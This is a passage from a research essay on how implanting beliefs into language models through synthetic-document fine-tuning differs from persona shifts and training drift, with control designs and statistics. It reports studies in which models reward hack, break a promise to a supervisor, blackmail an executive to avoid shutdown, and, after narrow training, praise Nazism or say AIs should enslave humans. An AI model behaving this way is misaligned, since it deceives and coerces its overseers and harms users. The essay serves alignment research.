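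The welfare interview is harder to interpret. The model could have judged that it met the Consortium's criteria and inferred that it was a moral person. It could also have adopted a familiar character from fiction, the AI that wants to survive. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents about AI systems can affect a model through its picture of itself. They trained on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack (exploit flaws in how a task is scored) but contained no examples of it. This training could either increase or decrease reward hacking. The personhood documents may have worked in the same way.

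*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* also reports weaker effects on distant questions, in this case after training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative beliefs. The resulting shifts were smaller on questions further from the training topics, though they still affected a separate task measuring gender bias. Political conversations express a persona as well as beliefs, so we cannot tell from this pattern which of the two had faded.

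### Why a prompt can have the larger effect

It would be natural to conclude from the bitcoin case that the prompted model believed in AI personhood more firmly than the trained one. (Prompts have also had stronger effects than training in work on models that claim to be conscious.) But the strength of an effect depends on how often a claim comes into play as well as on how firmly the model holds it:

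share of changed answers = share in which the claim comes into play × share of those that change

Suppose the trained model recalls the Consortium in 40 per cent of its answers and sympathises with the AI in 95 per cent of those. It then sympathises in 0.40 × 0.95 = 38 per cent of all answers, which matches the observed figure. Suppose the prompted model has the Consortium in view every time but sympathises in only 60 per cent of its answers. The prompt would have the larger effect overall, even though the trained belief was more influential whenever the model used it. (Only the 38 per cent comes from the experiment.)

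The researcher suspected something of this kind, because most of the 50 questions did not mention the year or call the AI "long-horizon". One conversation shows how such a cue might work. A user asked the trained model whether it was acceptable to delete an annoying language model, and it raised no serious objection. After the user added that the program was a long-horizon agent, the model's reasoning mentioned the 2027 assessment and the possibility that deletion might be like ending a person's life.

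A model may hold an implanted claim but fail to use it on a moral question where it matters because precautions such as the marker worked too well. To test for this, researchers could add a short cue to every question and give the same cued questions to the original model. If the cue moved the trained model's answers much further than the original's, the trained model probably held the belief but had not been using it.

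A prompt can also be stronger because the model treats it as an instruction. Slocum and colleagues told one model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions about the fact but poorly when asked to examine its reasoning. A judge who saw only the direct answers could have mistaken the pretence for belief. Nobody told the prompted model in the personhood experiment to pretend, but it may still have treated the long description in its prompt as the premise of an exercise.

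A small result from Sutradhar and Roger suggests that nearly the same words can affect a model more as an instruction than as information. After training Qwen3.6-27B with their method, they gave it a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It did so in 11 of 60 runs with no stated goal, in 23 when the system prompt told it that its primary goal was to achieve results rather than worry about ethics, and in 14 when the tag stated the same goal as a fact about the assistant. The comparison rests on this one goal, since three others did not increase blackmail in either place, and they do not claim that the model believed the facts about its own situation. Putting "Nobody has free will" in a system prompt could likewise lead a model to answer as it thinks the prompt's author wants.

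Another advantage of the prompt is that it puts all the premises in the model's context. The description of AI personhood included the Consortium's criteria, its findings and its moral conclusion in a few paragraphs. A trained model has to recall these from thousands of documents before it can combine them. A prompt might therefore produce more reasoning from the claim even if the model held the claim less firmly. So a large effect from a prompt doesn't show that the model was only playing along.

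### What the comparison can establish about the route

Comparing a prompt with training is most useful for detecting drift. Suppose both make a model give the reformed killer a shorter sentence, and both leave its treatment of dangerous offenders and weak essays unchanged. Drift could produce that pattern in the trained model only by coincidence, and couldn't produce it in the prompted model at all. The researchers would need to compare the pattern across questions, because a weak belief combined with general softening could produce the same average shift as a strong belief.

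When prompting and training give different results, there are several possible explanations. A shift that appears only after training could be drift, or the model may never have accepted the claim when it read it in a prompt. A shift that appears only with a prompt could come from obedience or role-play, or the trained model may have failed to recall the claim. In the personhood experiment, the researcher did not run the audits on the prompted model, so we do not know whether a prompt would have had more effect than training in the workplace scenarios too.

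Comparing a belief stated in the prompt with one trained into the weights does little to separate belief from persona. A prompt or training document that denies free will can supply a premise, but it can also suggest the persona of a lenient determinist. It would help to keep the claim constant and have the prompt present it as a finding in a reference work, as an assumption for the sake of argument, or as the opinion of a character the model should play. If the sentence the model recommends falls by the same amount each time, but the secular, reformist attitudes appear only when it plays the character, the lower sentence probably does not depend on that character.

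Prompt-conditioned SDF offers a cleaner design, though its developers built it for other purposes. Researchers could put the denial of free will in the tag, then its affirmation, then an irrelevant fact, and ask the same moral questions each time. Because the trained weights would be the same in all three cases, drift could not by itself explain a difference between the answers. The model would also be more likely than an ordinary prompted model to treat the claim as its own knowledge. But the denial could still change the model's persona, and the method would first have to work for philosophical claims, which are unlike the factual claims in its training.

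We could learn more about personas by changing the form of the training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained models to show compassion towards animals, which is a value rather than a metaphysical belief. Their model trained on documents scored 77 per cent on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, while a similar approach using instruction and response pairs scored 40 per cent. Concern for humans also increased, which could be explained by either a more compassionate character or a general principle that suffering matters.

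Slocum and colleagues found that invented conversations instilled factual beliefs about as well as documents did, provided the model learned to predict both the user's and the assistant's words. The persona selection model predicts that conversations would change the assistant's character more than documents would. Researchers could train one model on conversations and another on documents, check that the belief is equally deep in both, and compare their moral answers. If the model trained on conversations gave lighter sentences than the other and showed the determinist's other attitudes, its persona would be the likely cause of the extra leniency. Researchers would still have to rule out a difference in drift, since training on conversations directly changes how the assistant replies.

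## Control implants that measure the effects of fine-tuning itself

Researchers can find out how much of a moral shift is fine-tuning drift by giving a second model a control implant, which is the same kind and amount of training on irrelevant or opposed content. Suppose one model learns that nobody has free will, another learns a false temperature for baking cakes, and both become more lenient towards the reformed killer. The increase in leniency they share can't come from a belief about free will.

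Researchers have measured drift after training models on false facts, descriptions of AI behaviour and claims about people's motives, but not after implanting a claim such as "free will does not exist".

### What training changes whatever the text says

Training on documents adjusts the same weights that determine how an assistant answers. After training, it may refuse less often, agree more readily or write longer answers, and each of these can change its moral score even if its moral opinions stay the same. If the original model declines to name a prison sentence for the worst crimes and the trained model names one, the average sentence rises because it now includes those crimes. A more agreeable model will say yes both when asked whether five years is enough and when asked whether an offender deserves ten. A longer answer has room for more qualifications, which a judge model may score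 as leniency.

After fine-tuning, some models no longer end their answers properly. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, describe answers that begin normally and then turn into random tokens or something like a web page. This happened in 2 to 10 per cent of answers from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but almost never with Kimi K2.5. Researchers usually discard such answers. If the target model produces more of them than the control does on difficult moral questions, the two models' remaining answers are no longer comparable, so the discard rate should appear next to the moral scores.

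Training can also damage a model's sense of what is real. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, asked models to complete sentences such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is". They used real things such as penicillin, famous fictional ones such as the Millennium Falcon, and names they had made up, such as tavoxidine. From the probability of "real" they calculated two quantities:

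separation = average P(real) for real things − average P(real) for unreal things

reality drift = separation before training − separation after training

Training Qwen3-14B with SDF on documents about AI behaviours, such as a concern for animal welfare, narrowed the gap between how likely it rated real things and made-up things to be real. Averaged over four such behaviours, the gap fell from 87 percentage points to 31. The model gave Harry Potter a 55 per cent chance of being real, up from 1 per cent, although the documents had nothing to do with him. Truth probes also showed a narrower gap, but mostly because real things looked less real.

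For moral questions, their measurement of preferences may matter more. They had models choose between pairs drawn from 500 items, fitted a probability P that the model prefers one item to the other, and averaged |2P − 1| over the pairs. The average is 1 if the model always has a firm preference and 0 if it chooses at random. It fell from 65 to 33 per cent for Qwen3-14B and from 85 to 42 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. If a model prefers a ten-year sentence to a five-year one 90 per cent of the time, and training halves the strength of all its preferences, it will then prefer ten years only 70 per cent of the time. It will look more lenient, though it has only become less decided, and a model that started out preferring five years would look harsher after the same training.

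Ordinary benchmarks can miss this damage. Sutradhar and Roger repeated the real-or-fictional test on models that had each learned one false fact through SDF. These models were much worse than the original model at telling real things from invented ones, yet their scores on three tests of knowledge, science and mathematics stayed within noise of the original model's. In Nutter and colleagues' experiment with false facts, however, the average score for general abilities fell from 79 to 64.

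### Recipes with less drift

The marker that Slocum and colleagues put in front of each document removes much of the reality drift. When Nutter and colleagues used it, belief in made-up things fell from 59 to 28 per cent, but the behaviour they wanted to train also weakened, by about 13 points out of 100. Højmark and Scheurer dropped the marker, and in some experiments the ordinary web pages too, because their models could recall implanted facts when asked but didn't use them in tasks. A researcher who wants a visible moral shift has the same reason to drop these precautions, so the experiments with the largest shifts may also have the most drift.

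Nutter and colleagues propose another way to reduce it, which they call grafting. They train on the documents before the model has become an assistant, record how the weights changed, and add that change to the finished assistant:

grafted model = finished assistant + change learned by the pretrained model

The grafted Qwen3-14B believed in the entities described in the documents as firmly as the ordinary SDF model did, but it separated real from made-up things by 70 points rather than 31. If a model trained to deny free will showed an equally large moral shift after grafting, drift would be a less likely cause. A smaller shift would be harder to interpret, because grafting can weaken an intended effect as well as an unwanted one. Llama 3.3 70B scored only 43 for showing the trained behaviour after grafting, compared with 75 after ordinary SDF.

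### Choosing what the control is about

The simplest control replaces the synthetic documents with ordinary text. Nutter and colleagues trained a pretrained model on synthetic documents before turning it into an assistant. For the control model, they replaced each document with web text of the same length in tokens, then gave both models the same later training. The model trained on the documents assigned the invented entities in them about a 95 per cent chance of being real. The control model assigned them a 53 per cent chance, although it was never trained on text about them. Without the control, we would have attributed the whole 95 per cent to the documents, so measurements of belief need a control as much as measurements of morals do.

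Training a control model on ordinary web text accounts for the effect of extra training, but not for the peculiarities of generated documents. Højmark and Scheurer found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in their synthetic data. Generated documents also present many invented people and institutions as real, which may teach a model to accept names it has never seen. Documents that assert an irrelevant claim in the same format are therefore a better control. The same language model should write both sets of documents, with the same mix of news articles and textbooks and about as many invented experts. The false baking temperature would work as the irrelevant claim, as long as none of the moral questions are about food safety.

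Fine-tuning a model on 40,000 documents about free will also exposes it to a lot of philosophy. That exposure might make it more likely to question ordinary opinions, including opinions about punishment, whichever philosophical claim the documents make. To control for this effect, the implanted claim should be a metaphysical one with no bearing on the moral questions, such as that numbers exist independently of human minds. If this claim lowered the killer's sentence as much as the denial of free will did, the cause would be the philosophical style or the kind of character it suggests, rather than an argument about desert.

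Documents about free will may also affect a model without changing its beliefs, because they keep mentioning blame, choice and causes. To control for this, researchers could train a control model on documents that attribute the claim to someone else, such as a group of philosophers, without endorsing it. But models can come to believe a claim from text that doesn't endorse it. When Slocum and colleagues told the model to pretend that the content was true, this fully prevented it from believing the false facts only if the training text was formatted as a chat. The original Llama model also rated many of their documents as obviously machine-written, but still came to believe them. The control is therefore useful only if researchers check that the control model has not acquired the belief.

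Researchers can shuffle the documents to keep the vocabulary but remove the claim, though the result depends on what they shuffle. Shuffling words produces nonsense that may damage the model more than the real documents would. Shuffling whole sentences leaves "nobody has free will" intact, so the model may still learn it. It would be better to shuffle the conclusions, so that half the documents affirm free will and half deny it, with the arguments rewritten to match. Experiments on role-play have used shuffled biographical facts in a similar way.

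Another possible cause is that someone else wrote the training text. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a post about supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on another model's answers, argues that much of the loss of ability comes from making a model reason in an unfamiliar style. It reports as evidence that training the model on generic answers it had written before the damage usually restored its original performance quickly. A control could therefore use the model's own text on neutral subjects. Comparing this control with one written by another model would show how much the unfamiliar style contributes. Researchers could also briefly train the model that denies free will on its own earlier answers, leaving out anything about morality. If it returned to its usual style and still recommended five years, the change in style probably did not cause that recommendation.

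### Implanting opposite beliefs

A contrastive implant trains two copies of a model on opposite claims and compares them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this method to test whether models' behaviour depends on what they believe is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores their answers during training. They trained one copy on documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences swapped. The documents described the preferences but never showed an AI system acting on them, so that the model could not simply copy the behaviour.

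They then put the models in a coding task where they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it. The models came from an early and a late stage of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The late model broke its promise in 87 per cent of cases when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and in 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early model, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

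The early model also shows why a copy trained on the opposite claim is a better comparison than the original model. Both copies broke their promises much less often than the original. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so many documents about honesty made honesty more salient, whichever side the documents said valued it. If they had trained only the copy that was taught its grader rewards finishing, they would have concluded that this belief makes a model more honest.

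They adopted the contrast after a simpler design failed. They had taught each model either what one party wanted, such as the grader or the users, or what European law required, and its behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever it was taught. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law required a certain style of code and inferred that the leadership must want it too. They call this belief transfer. Similarly, a model given an implant about free will might infer that courts and voters have become more lenient, and then recommend what it thinks they would accept.

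Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, applied the contrastive method to beliefs about people. They had a language model write documents based on 1,625 situations in which someone uses an AI assistant, with four versions of each document. The versions shared the same task, genre, outline and target length, but gave users different motives: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing their own legitimate goals, or just finishing the task. The last two motives were controls for the contrast between helping and exploiting. They trained Qwen3-32B three times on each version.

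In one test the model had ten dollars and could send some to another player. The amount tripled on the way, and the other player could return part of it. When the model knew nothing about the other player's past behaviour, it sent more after either kind of training than the original model did, even when the documents had described users as exploiters. Compared only with the original model, those documents would seem to have made it more trusting. Compared with the model that had read about helpful users, it was less trusting. (The same experiment on another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, put the two trained versions on either side of the original, so the shared increase is not a general rule.)

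Kumar and colleagues also varied who decided how much money came back. After seeing ten exchanges in which the other player had returned little, the model that had read about exploiters sent 8 cents to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. General stinginess would have reduced both amounts, so the result is evidence against drift. It doesn't rule out a persona shift, since a cynical character would also distrust people more than machines, and this model had the highest scores for narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness. When the researchers limited how far the model could move from its usual assistant persona, most of the differences in trust remained.

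For free will, the opposite implant would affirm that people have it. If the model already believed this, affirming it might have little effect on the model's moral answers, and the difference between the two copies would come mostly from the denial. The two sets of documents would also suggest opposite characters, a lenient determinist and a stern believer in responsibility. Comparing the two copies removes the drift they share, but it may increase the effect of a persona.

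### Subtracting the control's shift

Once both models have answered the same moral questions, researchers can subtract the control implant's shift from the target implant's. Statisticians call the result a difference-in-differences:

(target after − original) − (control after − original)

The table gives an example with invented numbers. The target implant denies free will, and the control implant is the claim about numbers. Each figure is the percentage of answers that agree with the statement, averaged over four training runs.

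| Statement | Original | Control | Target | Control shift | Target shift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reformed killer should serve ten more years | 80 | 72 | 45 | −8 | −35 | −27 |
| A man who will very probably kill again should stay in prison | 90 | 83 | 81 | −7 | −9 | −2 |
| The rescuer truly deserves praise | 85 | 88 | 60 | +3 | −25 | −28 |
| The weak essay should fail | 60 | 48 | 47 | −12 | −13 | −1 |

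Both implants made the model more lenient about the essay by nearly the same amount, so that change looks like drift. The killer's sentence and the rescuer's praise changed much more under the target implant. Averaging all four statements would have hidden this pattern, so the subtraction should be done item by item. The pattern fits the argument about desert, though a character who already accepted that argument would produce it too.

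When both implants start from the same model, the original model's score cancels out of the formula, and the difference is the target's score minus the control's. We still need the original score to measure the drift and to notice cases like Højmark and colleagues' early model, where both copies moved in the same direction.

Subtraction also assumes that the effects of drift and belief are additive. This is doubtful near 0 or 100 per cent, where a score has little room to move. Højmark and colleagues therefore compare log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of percentages. On this scale, a fall from 80 to 72 per cent is about as large as a fall from 98 to 97. Using log-odds won't help if drift and belief interact, for instance if a model with a weaker sense of what is real accepts the denial of free will more readily.

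### Variation across training runs

Two training runs on the same documents give slightly different models, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the documents. A number called a seed determines these choices. Suppose the four target runs behind the table's first row scored 38, 43, 47 and 52, and the four control runs scored 66, 70, 74 and 78. Their averages are 45 and 72, as in the table, but a researcher who trained only one model of each kind could have found a difference as small as 14 points or as large as 40.

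We can use this spread to judge how reliable the difference is. The sample variances are 35.3 for the target runs and 26.7 for the control runs, so the standard error of the difference is:

√(35.3/4 + 26.7/4) ≈ 3.9 points

A 95 per cent interval for the difference then runs from about −37 to −17, which excludes zero. If the runs varied as much on the question about the dangerous offender, the interval around −2 would run from about −12 to +8. Any effect of the belief on that question would then probably be smaller than its effect on the question about the reformed killer, but we could not conclude that there was no effect.

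Collecting more answers from the same trained model makes that model's score more precise, but a model trained with another seed might still score differently. Højmark and colleagues trained one model for each combination of parties, preference and direction, and their error bars reflect the number of answers they sampled. They partly made up for this by averaging over three features of coding style. Kumar and colleagues trained three models per condition, and the amount their distrustful models gave away when they could get nothing back varied considerably between seeds. The damage from SDF seems to vary less. When Nutter and colleagues repeated one comparison with three seeds, grafting's advantage in separation stayed between 37 and 44 points.

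### Where controls fail

An irrelevant belief can also suggest a persona. The claim that numbers exist independently of human minds may suggest an academic philosopher, who may have typical views on prisons. Even a false baking temperature might suggest a cook, or someone careless with facts. The subtraction then removes too much from the target's shift if the character is lenient, and too little if the character is stern. *sdf_can_detangle_em*, an unreviewed set of trained models from a study of emergent misalignment, had a similar problem. Its documents were written to implant different beliefs, but later measurements by its developers showed that the way the documents assigned fault was tied to character. The documents also differed in whether the harm they described had happened or been averted.

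Implanting several irrelevant claims is safer than implanting one, because the personas associated with them are unlikely to share the same moral opinions. Researchers could implant 19 and compare the shift each one causes with the shift caused by the target claim, the denial of free will. If the target were no different from the rest, it would have only a one in 20 chance of producing the largest shift. Generating the extra documents would cost about $1,500 at the $80 per claim that Slocum and colleagues paid, plus the cost of training.

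Two sets of documents can also match in token count but differ in how predictable they are to the model. Training changes the weights more when the model gave the actual next word a low probability. If the original model gives more probability to claims that people have free will than to claims that they don't, documents that deny free will may be less predictable than documents that affirm it, and so may cause more drift. The subtraction would leave that extra drift in the result, where it would look like an effect of the belief.

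Researchers can check for this before training by measuring how well the original model predicts each set of documents. After training, they can compare how far each model's weights moved and how much reality drift it shows. If the models still differ on these measures, researchers can compare checkpoints from different points in training. Nutter and colleagues did something similar with false facts. They took the earliest checkpoint of the ordinary SDF model that believed the facts as strongly as the grafted model did, and it still showed more drift than the grafted model. For a moral experiment, researchers could instead choose checkpoints of the target and control models with equal drift and test whether the models still differ on the killer's sentence.

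## Emergent misalignment and how its pattern differs from a belief's effects

Control implants can show how much of a moral shift comes from training itself, but the rest could still come from either a belief or a persona. Emergent misalignment can help tell these apart because it is the most thoroughly studied case where narrow training seems to have changed a model's persona. A model trained on bad examples of one narrow kind can become harmful in many other areas. The experiments did not implant metaphysical beliefs, so they show what one kind of persona shift may look like, and we have to predict how a belief's effects would differ.

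### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe how they fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model made by OpenAI, on 6,000 requests for help with programming. Every reply in the training data was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. On new programming requests, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also praised Nazi ideology, claimed that AIs should enslave humans, and gave illegal advice to people who had asked about something harmless. (The group first reported this in February 2025.)

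They measured the effect with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model acted as judge and scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, use the same method and spell out the scoring rule:

misalignment rate = answers with alignment below 30 and coherence above 50 ÷ all answers

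The coherence condition stops nonsense from counting as harm. The original GPT-4o had a rate of 0 per cent, the fine-tuned GPT-4o about 20 per cent, and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 about 50 per cent. These rates depend heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the 20 per cent comes from eight selected questions and the same experiment gave 6 per cent on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

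Betley and colleagues compared this model with three controls. One learned from secure code. Another learned to comply with harmful requests. It complied with them but didn't volunteer harm on other subjects. The third, mentioned earlier, learned from examples in which the user asks for the insecure code, for instance to teach a security class. None became broadly misaligned in a similar way. Like Marks and colleagues, Betley and colleagues suggest that what matters is the intention the replies seem to reveal.

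### Smaller models and harmless data

Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion weights, small enough for many researchers to study. According to Betley and colleagues' summary of that work, training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports gave misalignment rates of up to 40 per cent.

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the effect after training on wrong answers in eight fields, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. It also appeared when they gave a reasoning model no examples at all and simply rewarded it for wrong answers. That model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or a character called AntiGPT, which is unusually direct evidence of a persona shift. (They also identified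 a "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o's activations.)

The training data need not contain anything harmful. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced some misalignment by training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. In another experiment from late 2025, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as that its favourite composer was Wagner. The 90 questions asked for answers in a distinctive format. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, report that models trained this way said they were Hitler 31 per cent of the time when asked their name in that format. They also gave misaligned answers to 11 per cent of the standard questions.

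Sharing Hitler's taste in music doesn't imply sharing his politics. As with the archaic bird names, the models seem to have identified Hitler from the combined answers and then adopted his other traits.

### The pattern of emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment reaches far beyond the topic of the training data, but not evenly. Betley and colleagues got more harmful answers when they asked the insecure-code model to write its replies as Python strings, which made the replies look more like the training data. The breadth also depends on how well the model has learned the narrow behaviour. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found that the rates inside and outside the training topic lie close to a straight line, on a scale that stretches percentages near 0 and 100. Changing the length of training mostly moved models along this line. A belief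 implant with few side effects may therefore just be weak.

Emergent misalignment changes models in a harmful direction, but the harm takes different forms in different models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour differed widely in which kinds had increased.

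Misaligned models are also inconsistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) asked a Qwen model trained on insecure code 350 questions, ten times each. It gave at least one harmful answer to 65 per cent of the questions, a larger share than in a single run. This inconsistency is only weak evidence for a persona, because we would expect it both from a model that sometimes speaks as a malicious character and from one that sometimes recalls an implanted belief.

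Only some misaligned models describe themselves as misaligned. Weckauff and colleagues gave each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned one in 96 to 100 per cent of runs. But those trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always chose the aligned one, despite giving many harmful answers. So a model that denies free will may have changed persona even if it describes itself as unchanged.

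### Inoculation prompting

Emergent misalignment also depends on the reason given in the training data for the bad behaviour, as the control about teaching a class suggests. Tan and colleagues turned this into a method called inoculation prompting, which adds a system prompt asking for the unwanted trait during training and removes it when the model is used. They first tried it on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

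In training on insecure code, a prompt that called the model "a malicious, evil assistant" removed almost all of the broad misalignment, but the model still learned to write insecure code. The same prompt also worked for the unpopular tastes. A placebo prompt that described the model as writing code, without mentioning errors, did not help.

Tan and colleagues think the prompt makes the examples less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. This would explain the results with Spanish, which don't involve anyone's character. Sensitivity to the stated reason therefore fits a persona shift but doesn't establish one.

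The prompt can also hide a trait instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with an educational excuse. The models were almost never misaligned on the standard questions, but they gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the question came with a note about preparing class materials. In the Hitler experiment, training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" usually suppressed the persona. Restoring that prompt brought the persona back almost every time, and even telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters often brought it back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts which bring back more of the suppressed behaviour produce activations closer to those of the original training prompt.

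Researchers could adapt the method to free will, though nobody seems to have done so. They could train a model on conversations in which the assistant denies free will, under a system prompt that describes a lenient, secular reformer, and then remove the prompt. If the model still denied free will and gave the reformed killer five years, but no longer had the reformer's other opinions, the reformer's persona probably didn't cause the lower sentence. The prompt might also weaken the belief, since a reformer's denial of free will is unsurprising, so researchers would have to measure belief depth again. They would also need to train a second model with a placebo prompt.

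### Is emergent misalignment a persona shift?

The comparison with beliefs is less useful if emergent misalignment has nothing to do with personas. Nadaf contrasts two kinds of explanation. On the inference account, which resembles the persona selection model, bad examples are evidence about who wrote them. On the accumulation account, training adjusts whatever weights help with the narrow task, and some of those weights also happen to affect other behaviour.

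Nadaf tested these accounts on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights by spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects. This produced more broad misalignment than combining separately trained weight changes could explain. That result supports the inference account, because bad advice in four subjects is better evidence of bad character than bad advice in one. But the inference account also predicts that insecure code will cause fewer misaligned answers when it comes with an educational excuse, and in the same model it caused at least as many (4.5 to 8.0 per cent with the excuse, 1.8 to 5.2 without).

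*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier alignment training, which would make the effect closer to drift. However, erosion can't be the whole explanation if models with little alignment training to lose are affected too. Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training as in the safety-trained version. Betley and colleagues also found misalignment in a pretrained model that had not been trained as an assistant, though they had to place their questions inside code and they advise caution about the exact rates.

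Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) present a stronger challenge in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They took 822 prompts from real users and measured how far each was from the harmful training data in the original model's activations. After training, models gave less harmful answers to more distant prompts (average rank correlation −0.73). When they instead prompted a model to act as an evil character, distance made no difference. They conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona.

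This is good evidence against the idea that the model becomes a villain everywhere. But training could make the villain more likely in some contexts than in others, which the persona selection model allows for. Dubiński and colleagues call such cases "conditional personas". Another of Li and colleagues' results is harder to explain this way. When they rewrote training data in a different format, for example by turning medical advice into Python functions, misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average. The advice was as bad as before, so it should have been similar evidence about its author.

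Other explanations are compatible with a persona shift. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises an argument that a model can fit the training data more stably by being harmful in general than by being harmful only in code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful training also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. It suggests training models in a way that preserves this ability and checking whether the assistant still becomes more like harmful characters.

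### What a belief should do instead

The table compares these findings with what we would expect if a model reasoned from the claim that nobody has free will. The last column contains predictions, not results.

| | Emergent misalignment | Reasoning from the denial of free will |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that change | Many unrelated ones, especially where the prompt resembles the training data | Those that depend on desert, such as retribution and praise |
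| Direction | Harmful | Depends on the model's other norms, and may be more humane |
| Repeated samples | A mixture of harmful and harmless answers | Similar answers, if the model recalls the belief each time |
| New wording or format | Can change the rate greatly | Little change, if the meaning is the same |
| Self-description | Bad in some models, good in others | The same character with a new opinion |
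| A reason or excuse in the training data | Often suppresses the effect on standard questions | Little change, if the belief is equally deep |

The direction of the change is the most useful difference. If a model gives the reformed killer five years instead of ten, its sentence has become more merciful, and a malicious character has no obvious motive for mercy. But a belief can also make answers worse. The belief that nobody deserves blame might lead a model to tell a thief not to feel guilty, which a judge could reasonably mark as harmful.

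A broad change in answers can also come from a single belief. Blame comes up in employment disputes, history essays and advice about marriage, so a belief about free will could change answers on all of these. The relevant evidence is whether the changed answers depend on judgments about what people deserve, regardless of how many subjects they cover.

### Running the misalignment questions on an implanted model

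Nobody seems to have published misalignment rates for a model taught to deny free will. (The nearest published scores are for models trained to claim consciousness.) The test would be cheap once the model existed:

1. Ask the original model, the control implant and the target implant the eight standard questions, with 30 answers per question, as Vetter and colleagues did.
2. Score all the answers with the same judge and thresholds, and report incoherent answers and refusals separately.
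3. Repeat the questions in a format that resembles the implant's training text, such as an encyclopaedia entry, to look for conditional misalignment.
4. Read every answer that the judge marks as misaligned, and note whether it depends on the claim about free will.

Thirty answers to each of eight questions make 240 per model. If none were misaligned and the answers were independent, the 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate would be about 3/240, or 1.25 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater because answers to the same question tend to be alike. Vetter and colleagues' models trained on good advice scored between 0 and 0.42 per cent, and the higher figure is equivalent to one answer in 240, so one misaligned answer from the target model would be no cause for concern.

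If the rate of misaligned answers rose equally in the control and target models, the likely cause would be drift. If the rate was 15 per cent in the target and near zero in the control, and the harmful answers had nothing to do with what people deserve, implanting the belief would have had an effect that the belief itself doesn't explain. A malicious persona would be a plausible cause, but it still might not have caused the killer's shorter sentence. The researchers could check whether the shorter sentences came mainly from the training runs with the most misaligned answers.

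Eight questions can miss a lot. The 3,202 test items that Domingues and colleagues collected would give a fuller picture, but the scores need careful interpretation when the model has an implanted belief. One of the eight behaviours the items cover is hallucination, and a model trained on documents full of invented experts may score badly on it without having become malicious.

The form of the implant also matters. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated features linked to misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. A model given a belief through SDF might therefore pass the test because it learned from documents, regardless of the characters those documents suggested. If Li and colleagues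 are right about distance, it might also pass because questions about making quick money are far from documents about free will.

### Why a low rate rules out only a villain

The persona we are most worried about in the juror example is a lenient determinist, who is not malicious. If asked how to make money quickly, this persona might suggest selling old furniture. If asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it might say it would close most of the prisons. A judge would probably score both answers as well aligned, so the model could have changed persona completely and still have a misalignment rate of zero.

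The threshold also hides smaller changes. If the average alignment score fell from 92 to 78 and no answer scored below 30, the rate would be zero before and after the implant. Researchers should therefore compare the whole distribution of scores, though this wouldn't reveal a character that is as kind as the original assistant and differs only in its views on religion and prisons.

A low rate of harmful answers is more informative when people associate the implanted belief with villains. For example, novels and films often have villains who believe nothing is right or wrong. If a model accepted that view and still gave harmless answers in several formats, implanting the belief probably hadn't made it speak as the stereotypical nihilist.

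## Persona features in a model's activations as a test

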